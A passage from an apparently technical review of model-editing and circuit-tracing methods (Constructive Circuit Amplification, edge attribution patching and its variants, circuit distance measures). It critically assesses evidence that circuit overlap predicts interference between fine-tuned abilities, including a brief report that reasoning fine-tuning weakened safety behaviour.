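where k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1. Because k̂ comes from the component's existing weights, the update is strongest on inputs for which the component already writes along v̂. ThinkEdit's projection is the special case in which λ equals minus the length of Wᵀv̂. In Steer2Edit, λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input. It is positive for components that write towards v on average, negative for those that write against it, and zero when g is close to zero. If the cut-off is 0.2, for example, components with g = 0.5 and g = −0.3 are edited in opposite directions, and one with g = 0.1 stays as it was.

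The researchers used this to make reasoning shorter, the opposite of ThinkEdit's aim. In comparisons with activation steering, which adds the direction as the model runs, they report an average 12.2% reduction in length at matched task performance. They used the same technique to make models safer and more truthful. Like reasoning length, safety and truthfulness are broad tendencies rather than rules of inference.

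### Constructive Circuit Amplification

A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong can often solve it on another attempt. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (December 2025) pairs a failed attempt with a successful one to find where the solution goes wrong and which model components favour the correct path.

For each problem, the researchers first let the model write a solution by always choosing the most likely next token. They then sampled less likely tokens until they had one right and one wrong solution. To find where the result changes, they took the beginning of the sampled solution and let the model finish it, again choosing the most likely token at each step. They repeated this, keeping one more token of the sampled solution each time. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

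In one of their problems, 38 of 67 pupils are girls. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct writes that 6 girls were absent, followed by "but". It goes on to reach the correct answer if the next word is "the", but not if it is "no". The two solutions first differ earlier, where one has a comma and the other a full stop, but the model can still reach the correct answer after either. A simpler version of the method, which picks the first difference between the solutions, would choose the punctuation.

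The next step is to find components that favour the desired token. The researchers gave every component i a number m_i between 0 and 1 and multiplied its output by 1 + m_i, so that a value of 1 doubles the output. The components are individual MLP neurons and the query, key and value parts of attention heads, which determine what a head attends to and what information it passes on. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the numbers to minimise

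−(z_desired − z_undesired) + λ Σ m_i

The scores z are the model's scores for the two tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The second term penalises every amplified component, so that only the most useful ones keep a high value. The resulting mask marks part of the network for training.

Finally, the researchers changed the weights of the marked components by gradient descent, again increasing the difference between the two scores. They ran 50 steps and kept the version that did best on separate validation problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

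| Model | Before | After, with mask | After, without mask | LoRA | Components in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 0.25% |

The mask made little difference to accuracy. Training every component on the same token pairs gave results within about a point of the masked version, slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the other two. The choice of token mattered far more. With the mask, training on pivotal tokens instead of the first tokens that differed raised the gain from 4.1 to 7.4 points in Gemma-2-9B and from 2.9 to 11.4 in Gemma-2-2B.

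The percentages in the last column also make the sub-network look smaller than it is, because they count components rather than weights. Nearly all the components are MLP neurons, each with a few thousand weights, whereas the query part of one attention head in Gemma-2-2B has about 590,000. That model has 208 query heads, and the masks contained 180 of them on average. The sub-network contains about 8% of the model's weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks contained about half of the query heads. Because the masks contain a small share of the neurons but a large share of the attention heads, they are weak evidence for a small, separate circuit for mathematics.

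To look for side effects, the researchers tested the models on exam questions in science and the humanities (MMLU), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). With pivotal tokens, the scores changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, both with and without the mask. LoRA's largest drop was 2.0 points on TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B, the model in which it also gained most on mathematics.

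The mask clearly seems to help in one comparison. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on the first difference between solutions, its mathematics score rose by 4.1 points with the mask and 4.2 without it, while its general-knowledge score fell by 0.4 points with the mask and 4.0 without it. Because the gains were almost equal, the smaller loss can't be explained simply by the masked version learning less. This result comes from one model and the weaker way of choosing tokens, so it would need to be repeated before anyone could rely on the mask to protect general knowledge.

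The comparison with LoRA is also hard to interpret because LoRA trained on complete problems from the benchmark, while the new method trained on individual tokens from the model's own solutions. LoRA was also very sensitive to the learning rate. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on mathematics was 85.0% at 3 × 10⁻⁵ but 66.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the unedited model. The reported LoRA score is the highest test-set score across all the learning rates, which if anything favours LoRA.

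GSM-Symbolic is built from 100 templates with 50 instances each, much like ContextHub, and the training and test problems share templates. The gain is therefore a kind of generality, since it includes improvement on new instances of the training templates. For Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained on only the 26 templates with accuracy below 80%. Separate results for the other 74 could have tested locality by showing whether the update broke solutions that previously worked, but the researchers report only the average over all 100. Similarly, the humanities part of MMLU includes questions on formal logic and logical fallacies, but the results don't list them separately.

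### Could a diagnosis target an inference rule?

Both diagnostic methods depend on a contrast between good and bad reasoning. For ThinkEdit the contrast is easy to obtain, because it only requires counting tokens. It is harder to obtain for modus tollens, because in the template from the first section the right answer is always False and the wrong ones are True or N/A. If an editor compared the model's average internal activity on problems it gets right with the average on problems it gets wrong, the difference could just represent the word "False". Strengthening it would then make that answer more likely on every other pattern too.

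Constructive Circuit Amplification would have the same problem if its training pairs came from a single logical template. Every pair would have "False" as the desired token, so the mask could select components that favour that word regardless of the premises. In the mathematics experiments, however, the desired token varies from one problem to the next.

A fairer contrast would vary the label and keep the inference the same. One could ask "Is A false?" as well as "Is A true?", so that modus tollens sometimes leads to True. One could also include denying-the-antecedent problems, where the desired answer is N/A. A component that tracks which part of the conditional the premise denies would then help on all of these problems, unlike one that merely favours "False", which would help on some and hurt on others.

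Searching for a pivotal token would also fail if the model answers in a single word, as in Lei and colleagues' experiments, because there are no written steps to search. The mistake then happens somewhere between the model's layers, and finding it requires tracing how information moves through them before the answer appears.

LoRA needs none of this preparation, since one corrected problem is enough to start an edit on any pattern. An editor could combine the approaches by letting LoRA change only the components that a diagnosis has identified. The results with and without the mask suggest that this would reduce accuracy on the target only slightly, but they don't show how much protection it would give. REdit, by Lei and colleagues, instead keeps the simple LoRA edit but reshapes the model's circuits first.

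## How circuits are traced and their overlap measured

Lei and colleagues claim that edits interfere with one another through shared circuitry. Testing this requires measuring which edges matter for each reasoning pattern and how much two sets of edges overlap.

### Activation patching

The most direct way to test whether an edge matters is to change the signal along it and measure the effect on the answer. Activation patching does this with a clean prompt that requires the behaviour under study and an altered prompt that doesn't.

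1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record a score s, such as the log-probability of the correct label.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output of every component.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but feed one component, v, the output that an earlier component, u, produced on the altered prompt. All other components still receive u's normal output.

The change in s is the effect of the edge from u to v. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is ln 0.4 − ln 0.8 = −0.69, so the edge was helping the model answer correctly. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a related technique, path patching, which measures the effect of a whole route through the network.

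However, this method requires a separate run for every edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 36 layers of 16 heads, has more than 200,000, counted the same way. Testing each one on ten prompts would take over two million runs.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), who introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with a straight-line approximation:

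EAP(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v s

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and altered prompts, and their difference is the change in the signal. The gradient ∇_v s measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in v's input during the clean run. It is taken with respect to this signal, rather than the weights as in training. Suppose u outputs (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (3, 2) on the altered one, and the gradient is (−0.2, 0.5). The difference is (2, 0), so the estimated effect is 2 × (−0.2) + 0 × 0.5 = −0.4. The second coordinate contributes nothing because it is the same on both prompts, even though the score is more sensitive to it.

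EAP gets all the signals from one run on each prompt, and all the gradients from one backward pass through the clean run. Syed and colleagues tested it on three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits. Overall, EAP recovered those circuits better than an automated search that patches edges one by one.

The scores were much less accurate than this suggests. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and on average they were about twice as large as those effects. These errors matter less for choosing the most important edges than for comparing edge weights, and Lei and colleagues' distances also compare weights.

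### The altered question

Lei and colleagues create each altered prompt by changing only the final question. The clean prompt asks for an inference, while the altered prompt asks for the status of the first variable in the premises, a task they call fact-checking. Their description is ambiguous. In "If A then B. Not B. Is A true?", the first variable is A, so taken literally the two prompts would be identical and every score would be zero. They presumably mean the first variable whose value a premise states, which here is B. On that reading, the two patterns from the first section give these pairs:

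| Premises | Clean question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| If strong erosion has shaped the land, it has steep mountains. It has no steep mountains. | Has strong erosion shaped it? (False) | Does it have steep mountains? (False) |
| If strong erosion has shaped the land, it has steep mountains. Strong erosion has not shaped it. | Does it have steep mountains? (N/A) | Has strong erosion shaped it? (False) |

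The two prompts contrast inference with recall. Both require the model to read the same premises and choose among the same three labels, so edges that do only this should carry similar signals in both runs and score close to zero. Edges that combine the conditional with the other premise should score higher, but so should edges that only represent which variable the question asks about, because that variable also differs between the prompts. Every pattern needs edges that represent the variable, so they could make unrelated circuits look alike.

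The contrast also misses any inference the model makes before it reaches the question. The premises come first and are the same in both prompts, and attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens, so the signals at the premise tokens are identical and contribute nothing to any EAP score. If the model infers "no erosion" as soon as it reads that there are no mountains, EAP can detect only how the model later retrieves that conclusion.

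Two circuits could also differ partly because one pattern's label matches the answer to the recall question and the other's doesn't. In the modus tollens pair, the correct answer to both questions is False. Suppose the model gives False a probability of 0.6 on the inference and 0.95 on the easier recall question. Replacing all the clean signals with altered ones would then raise the score by 0.46, although patching is supposed to remove the ability to answer. In the denying-the-antecedent pair, the same replacement might reduce the probability of N/A from 0.6 to 0.05, which lowers the score by 2.48.

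Hanna and colleagues avoid this by using minimal pairs that fit the same task but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". A similar pair for modus tollens would keep the question and change the second premise to "It has steep mountains". The correct label would then change from False to N/A, and EAP could detect processing from the changed premise onwards. The two prompts would also be almost equal in length, which helps because EAP subtracts signals token by token, so the prompts have to line up. Lei and colleagues don't explain how they align questions of different lengths.

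Another option is to remove the information that the model needs. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the most revealing words with a mask token. For sentiment classification, these were the words that expressed the sentiment, and for question answering, they were the answer in the passage. With other mask tokens, the edge rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.72 with the original rankings, so the choice of token had some influence.

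### From scores to a circuit

Lei and colleagues calculate EAP scores for ten instances of a pattern, average them and reverse the sign:

w(e) = −(1/10) Σ EAP_k(e)

A positive weight w(e) means that patching the edge e would make the correct label less likely. The circuit is the 5% of edges with the highest weights. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this is probably over 10,000 edges, which is a large circuit. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1 to 2% of the edges in a much smaller model.

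Averaging reduces noise from the subject matter of individual problems, but it also hides how consistent an edge is. An edge that scores 10 on one instance and 0 on the other nine has the same average as one that scores 1 on all ten. The average also tends to give more weight to instances where the correct label has a lower probability p, because the gradient of log p is roughly proportional to 1 − p. Other things being equal, an instance with p = 0.4 has 60 times as much influence on the average as one with p = 0.99.

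Keeping the highest weights also excludes edges that push the model towards a wrong answer. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps strong edges of both kinds, and Hanna and colleagues warn that ranking by signed score discards components with important negative effects. This omission could be serious for reasoning editing, because when a model gets modus tollens wrong, the edges that favour the wrong label may be the ones an edit has to weaken.

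To check a circuit, researchers can run the model with the circuit's edges intact and altered signals on all the others. Hanna and colleagues measure the circuit's faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the score in this run, b is the whole model's score on the clean prompt and b′ is its score on the altered one. A value of 1 means the circuit alone accounts for the difference in score between the prompts. Li and colleagues instead patched the edges they had selected, and found that this harmed performance much more than patching the same number of random edges. Lei and colleagues don't report either test for their logic circuits.

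### EAP-IG and relevance patching

EAP can miss an important edge when the score is flat near the clean signal. Suppose the score rises by 1 as the signal goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat above 1. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching the edge would lower the score by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates that patching it has no effect.

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They blend the prompts' token vectors in different proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

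EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v s(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ are the token vectors of the clean and altered prompts. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method still takes far less compute than patching every edge.

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. It works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the signals in proportion to what each contributed. To do this, it treats some input-dependent quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. In the example, RelP's coefficient is the output divided by the input, 1/2, rather than the slope.

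| Method | Coefficient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 (slope at 2) | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 0.4 (average slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) | −0.8 |
| RelP | 0.5 (output divided by input) | −1 |
| Activation patching | None | −1 |

RelP's estimate is exact here only because the altered signal is zero. If the altered signal were 1, patching would change nothing, but RelP would still estimate an effect of −0.5.

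Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores correlated with those from real patching at above 0.8, and more strongly than EAP's did. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block. But on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from real patching exceeded 0.8.

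Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a similar name-completion task to test whole components rather than edges. For MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 using ordinary gradients and 0.956 using RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention heads. RelP also requires choosing some rules to suit each model's architecture.

Lei and colleagues used the original EAP. In their case study, the two logical patterns overlapped mainly in MLP blocks, where the gradient approximation did especially badly in the RelP experiments. The overlap may be real, but it would be more convincing if it also appeared with EAP-IG or RelP.

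### Edges, components and neurons

A circuit also depends on which units the researcher treats as nodes. Lei and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP block as one node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares this with treating each MLP neuron as a node. The models in that paper have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

If modus tollens and denying the antecedent use different neurons in the same MLP block, circuits made of whole components will show an overlap that may not exist at the level of neurons. Tracing individual neurons avoids this problem but may split one mechanism into pieces that vary from instance to instance. Li and Subramani found that the choice of unit strongly affects how task-specific a circuit appears.

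Comparing edges rather than nodes can make circuits look more separate than they are. An edge in this graph has no adjustable weights, because the residual stream simply passes one component's output to another, so an edit changes the weights of the components at either end. Suppose one pattern depends on the edge from MLP block 21 to a head in layer 23, and another on the edge from the same block to MLP block 22. The two circuits share no edges, yet changing the weights of block 21 could disturb both patterns. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, every pair of tasks shared at least 25% of their nodes but often only 5 to 15% of their edges.

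### Three distances

The simplest measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It counts a barely relevant edge as much as an essential one. Hanna and colleagues therefore suggested a measure that weights edges by importance, such as a weighted edit distance. Lei and colleagues use three weighted distances.

The weighted Jaccard distance replaces the two counts with sums over all the edges in either circuit:

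d_Jac = 1 − Σ min(w_i, w_j) / (Σ max(w_i, w_j) + ε)

Here w_i and w_j are an edge's weights in circuits i and j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The "edit" distance, which has nothing to do with editing the model, adds up the changes in weight that would turn one circuit into the other:

d_Edit = Σ |w_i − w_j| / (Σ max(w_i, w_j) + ε)

Suppose three edges have weights of (4, 2, 0) in one circuit and (2, 2, 4) in the other. The smaller weights add up to 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and the larger to 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. Ignoring ε, the weighted Jaccard distance is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The differences add up to 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, so the edit distance is also 6/10 = 0.6.

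The two distances always agree in this way. For any two numbers, the larger minus the smaller equals the absolute difference, so

d_Jac = (Σ max − Σ min + ε) / (Σ max + ε) = d_Edit + ε / (Σ max + ε)

The last term is negligible. Lei and colleagues call their three measures complementary, but the Jaccard and edit distances are effectively the same measure, so getting the same result with both adds no evidence.

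The optimal transport distance, by contrast, depends on where the edges are. Each circuit's weights are divided by their total, and weight is then moved between edges until the circuits match. The distance is the smallest possible sum of each weight moved multiplied by how far it moves. In the example, the normalised weights are (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the edges are at layers 1, 2 and 5, and how far weight moves is measured as the difference in layers, the smallest sum comes from moving 5/12 of the weight from layer 1 to layer 5, which adds 5/12 × 4 = 20/12, and 1/12 from layer 2 to layer 5, which adds 1/12 × 3 = 3/12. The distance is 23/12, or about 1.92.

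The table compares the circuit (4, 2, 0) with this circuit and two variations.

| Other circuit | Weighted Jaccard | Edit | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 4), third edge at layer 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.92 |
| (2, 2, 4), third edge at layer 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Moving the third edge to layer 3 halves the transport distance but doesn't change the other two measures. The transport distance therefore depends heavily on the cost of moving weight between edges. Lei and colleagues say only that this cost could reflect properties such as layer, head and type, so readers can't recalculate their transport distances from the paper alone.

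All three distances are the same in both directions, but editing one pattern may affect a second more than editing the second affects the first. Hanna and colleagues tried a measure that can differ by direction, in which they ran one task's circuit on another task. The circuit for naming a word's category reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital city's country, while the country circuit reached only 0.2 on naming a word's category. They think much of this difference arises because the category circuit is larger.

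Another weakness of the Jaccard and edit distances is that they depend on the overall size of the weights, as the last row of the table shows. The circuit (2, 1, 0) uses the same edges as (4, 2, 0) in the same proportions, but its distance is 0.5 because all its weights are half as large. A pattern that the model answers confidently will tend to have small weights, since the gradients are small, so it will seem far from a pattern that the model answers less confidently, even if the two use identical edges. An edit is also less likely to overturn confident answers, so differences in confidence alone could make large distances correlate with low interference. Optimal transport avoids this problem by normalising the weights, which makes it the more informative of the two distinct measures, provided that its cost is sensible.

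## Direct tests of whether interference follows circuit overlap

Lei and colleagues tested their central claim by editing one reasoning pattern at a time and comparing the effect on every other pattern with the distance between the two patterns' circuits. The effect was larger when the circuits were closer, a relationship they call the Circuit-Interference Law. Research on ordinary fine-tuning also links overlap to interference, but in some studies, training on one task improves performance on the tasks that overlap with it most.

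### The Circuit-Interference Law

For each pattern i, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few instances. They measured its accuracy on held-out problems from another pattern j before and after this edit, and defined interference as the size of the change:

Δ(i→j) = |accuracy on j after editing i − accuracy on j before|

They then fitted a straight line that predicts interference from the circuit distance d:

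Δ(i→j) ≈ α + β d(i, j)

The slope β and the Pearson correlation were negative for all three distances, and stayed negative when the researchers varied the amount of editing, the random seed and the sample of problems. The Pearson correlation is −1 when all the points lie on a falling line and 0 when there is no linear trend. However, the researchers show the strength of the relation only in plots and give no values for the slope or correlation in the text. The strength matters because distance would account for only 9% of the variation in interference if the correlation were −0.3, but 81% if it were −0.9.

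In their abstract, Lei and colleagues describe the law as interference being "proportional" to overlap. In the section on the experiment, they claim only that the relation is monotone, meaning that a smaller distance between circuits always goes with more interference. The regression supports a still weaker claim, that interference tends to be greater when circuits are closer.

Proportionality would also require patterns with no overlap to have no effect on each other. If overlap o is 1 − d, as it is for the weighted Jaccard distance, the line becomes

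Δ ≈ (α + β) − βo

Interference is proportional to overlap only if α + β = 0. If α were 12 percentage points and β were −10, two patterns with no overlap would still interfere by 2 points, and doubling the overlap from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise interference from 4 points to 6. The slope β would be negative, as Lei and colleagues found, but interference wouldn't be proportional to overlap. In practice, α + β is the interference that would remain if an editor separated the two circuits completely.

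### Improvements that count as interference

Because Δ is an absolute value, an edit that improves performance on another pattern counts as interference as much as one that harms it. In the invented example below, the model correctly answers 30 of 60 problems from another pattern before the edit.

| Effect of the edit on the other pattern | Interference | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes 6 wrong answers and breaks none | 10 points | 100% |
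| Breaks 6 right answers and fixes none | 10 points | 80% |
| Fixes 6 and breaks 6 | 0 points | 80% |

The plots would look the same whether patterns with similar circuits mostly improved together or mostly damaged each other, so the law could hold even if overlap were useless for predicting locality.

Taking the absolute value also makes random fluctuations look like slight interference, even between unrelated patterns. Suppose an edit changes whether six of the 60 answers are correct, and each change is equally likely to fix an answer or break one. The expected change in accuracy is zero, but Δ averages about 3 points. Lei and colleagues must have had the signed changes to calculate Δ, so they could plot those changes against distance without new experiments.

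### The relation after reshaping

Circuit overlap might also correlate with interference without causing it. Two patterns may have similar circuits and respond alike to an edit because they share similar wording and the same correct label. A stronger test would be to change the overlap and check whether interference also changes.

Lei and colleagues come closest to a direct test by comparing the model before and after circuit reshaping, which trains it to use similar circuits for problems with the same pattern and different circuits for problems with different patterns. After reshaping, edits had a larger effect on other problems with the same pattern and a smaller effect on problems with different patterns. The two groups also became easier to tell apart by circuit distance. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to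 the other.

This is better evidence than the original correlation because the researchers changed the circuits before making the edits. But reshaping changes more than overlap. It also penalizes changes to predictions on problems the model already gets right, and it slightly raised accuracy even before any edit. Either could have made later edits less disruptive. The ablation tests don't include a useful control, which would be a model trained for equally long with the same protections but without the term that separates circuits.

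The separation between the two groups also doesn't show that distance predicts interference among different patterns. Suppose problems with the same pattern have circuits about 0.2 apart and edits change their accuracy by 20 points, while problems with different patterns have circuits about 0.8 apart and change by 5 points. A line fitted to all the data would slope downwards even if distance made no difference within either group. Locality depends on the relation between distance and interference among different patterns.

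### Overlap between like and unlike tasks

Li and colleagues examined the same question in ordinary fine-tuning, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. They had two datasets for each of three tasks:

- Sentiment classification: Yelp (reviews of businesses) and SST-2 (film reviews).
- Question answering: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and CoQA (questions in a conversation).
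- English–French translation: KDE4 (software text) and Tatoeba (everyday sentences).

They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on one dataset at a time, then compared its performance on the other datasets with that of the pre-trained model. They defined the important components for each task as those connected by the 400 edges with the highest EAP scores. In their tests, these edges alone preserved at least 90% of the original performance. Nearly all the published overlaps are multiples of 0.25%, so each is probably the number of shared edges divided by 400.

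Training on a similar task improved performance in 23 of the 24 cases across the four models. The exception was Qwen2-0.5B, whose performance on KDE4 fell by 9.92% after training on Tatoeba. Training on a different kind of task generally made performance worse, even when circuit overlap was about the same. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 Small and treats unsigned changes between different kinds of task as losses.

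| Tested on | Fine-tuned on | Overlap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | SQuAD (also question answering) | 37.00% | +216% |
| CoQA | SST-2 (sentiment) | 36.75% | −48% |
| SQuAD | CoQA (also question answering) | 36.50% | +319% |
| SQuAD | SST-2 (sentiment) | 36.00% | −47% |
| SST-2 | Yelp (also sentiment) | 45.25% | +47% |
| SST-2 | KDE4 (translation) | 41.75% | −7% |

Some of the large gains may come from learning the expected answer format, since the pre-trained GPT-2 was poor at question answering. Even so, the overlap between two circuits doesn't determine whether training on one task helps or harms the other.

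Li and colleagues argue that overlap does predict the amount of damage if one considers only unlike tasks. They report a positive correlation between overlap and loss in all four models, including 0.5 in GPT-2. Their full table of results doesn't clearly support this. It contains 24 unlike pairs for each model, and if every change is a loss, the Pearson correlations are:

| Model | Correlation between overlap and loss |
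|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.28 |

Only the correlation for Qwen2 is both positive and fairly strong. The correlation for GPT-2 stays close to zero even when calculated with ranks instead of raw values. In Llama-2-7B, the largest loss (88% on Tatoeba after training on SQuAD) occurred at the lowest overlap, 3.5%, while the highest overlap among unlike tasks, 46.75%, went with a loss of only 2.2%. The table doesn't show whether changes between unlike tasks were gains or losses, and these correlations would be different if some were gains.

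Another result from the same paper suggests why circuit overlap could predict damage poorly. The layers whose attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning were often not the layers with the highest EAP scores. EAP finds the components that matter for a task, but the harm to another task also depends on which components training changes, and two circuits may share components that training barely alters.

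### Freezing the shared components

To test whether shared components cause the damage, Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks had in common, fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task, and tested it on the other. The table shows its performance relative to that of a model fine-tuned without freezing.

| Fine-tuned on → tested on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation → question answering | +3.54% | +44.47% |
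| Question answering → translation | +45.74% | +84.34% |
| Sentiment → translation | +7.91% | +77.99% |
| Sentiment → question answering | +41.93% | +83.82% |
| Translation → sentiment | Not reported | +2.05% |
| Question answering → sentiment | Not reported | Not reported |

Freezing helped in all nine reported runs. The three missing combinations all test sentiment, and the only reported sentiment run had the smallest gain in the table.

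This tests causation more directly than a correlation does, but it lacks a control that freezes the same number of weights elsewhere. That control matters because freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it. The shared components probably include many MLP blocks, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights and which Li and colleagues found to be overrepresented among the important components.

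It is also unclear how well the frozen models learned the new task. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that training only the attention layers preserved 93% accuracy on facts the model already knew, compared with 78% when they trained the whole model. But the attention-only model learned 1% of the new facts, while the fully trained model learned 95%. Freezing may have protected the second task in Li and colleagues' experiment partly by preventing the model from learning the first.

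Some of the gains are also too large to be recovered performance, which is how Li and colleagues explain them. Training Llama-3.2-1B on question answering had reduced its translation scores by 4 to 13%, depending on the datasets. Undoing the largest of these losses would raise the score by less than 15%, but freezing raised it by 46%. If the two sets of results are comparable, the frozen model translated better than the original model, which protecting shared components can't explain by itself.

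### Reasoning and safety

Strengthening one ability can weaken a seemingly unrelated one. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models gave harmful responses to dangerous requests. Training on solutions with written reasoning raised this rate by an average of 5.27 percentage points. Training on the same problem texts with a task that only required copying earlier information changed it by −0.05 points. The increase therefore came from learning to reason, not from reading mathematical text.

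The researchers then identified neurons that were critical for safety by intervening on them. Mathematical training changed these neurons more than it changed control neurons. They quantified the connection with a new measure of entanglement, which is high when safety falls and mathematical performance rises within the same group of neurons. This measure correlated strongly with forgetting across tasks.

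That correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because the entanglement measure already includes a fall in safety and so is bound to have some relation to the loss of safe behaviour. The measure also describes damage after training rather than overlap beforehand, so it can't be used to predict that damage. The greater change in safety-critical neurons is more useful evidence that the two abilities share parts of the model.

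Yan and colleagues also found that the effect on safety depended on the reasoning in the solutions. They used another language model to rewrite longer solutions into two versions of similar length. One contained habits that save effort, such as seeking simple confirmation of a first answer or following only part of an instruction, and the other had these habits removed. Training on the first version increased harmful responses in all eight models, while training on the second reduced them in five. Both versions taught mathematics and probably relied on many of the same parts of the model, but they often had opposite effects on safety.

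### New facts and similar keys

Kaplan and colleagues varied overlap more carefully by teaching a model fictional places, each paired with a real country. Some places had names made from parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers then checked whether the model could still recall facts that it had previously answered correctly and that were not in the training data.

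The model learned both kinds of invented facts completely. After a million new facts, accuracy on the old ones fell by 39 percentage points when the new facts used city-like names, but by only 0 to 4 points across all the tests with random identifiers. A general lack of storage space can't easily explain this difference, because the number of new facts was the same.

The researchers also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with parts of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of the invented names were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

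| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that overlap can predict damage, because the researchers controlled the names, measured similarity before training and kept the task the same. The relation is monotone but not proportional. From the first row to the last, similarity increased by slightly more than half, while the loss of accuracy increased nearly fivefold.

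The type of overlap also differs from the one Lei and colleagues measured, because similar keys don't necessarily mean similar circuits. All the invented facts concern the country of a place, so the model may use many of the same attention heads and MLP blocks for both kinds of name. If it does, comparing circuits made of whole components would not reveal the difference that mattered most in this experiment.

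Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified memory, much like the one behind ROME. The memory pairs each subject's key k with the output direction u of its answer. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score for answer y on a stored subject h by approximately

δ_y(h) = η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answers' directions, weighted by the model's current prediction for the new subject. The key overlap k_j · k_h determines how strongly the new fact affects the stored one, and the factor in square brackets determines which answers gain and which lose.

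For example, suppose Greece and Italy are the only possible answers, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model initially gives each a probability of 50% for Bergadena. The learning rate is 1, and the key overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece then raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.35 and lowers that of Italy by 0.35. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Italy has the opposite effect, so it strengthens the old fact that Milan is in Italy. With a key overlap of 0.1, each score would change by only 0.05.

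For a single linear layer, the gradient dot product that governs interference between two reasoning problems is the product of two factors. One compares the layer's inputs on the two problems, and the other compares the changes that training would make to its outputs. If we know only that the inputs are similar, we can expect training on one problem to affect the other, but we can't predict whether it will help or hurt.

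Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model is more likely to forget a fact when the learning rate is higher or the fact's accumulated squared overlap with new facts is larger, and less likely when the fact's answer starts with a larger lead over the next-best one. They present this estimate as a way to predict which facts are more vulnerable, rather than exactly how much the model will forget.

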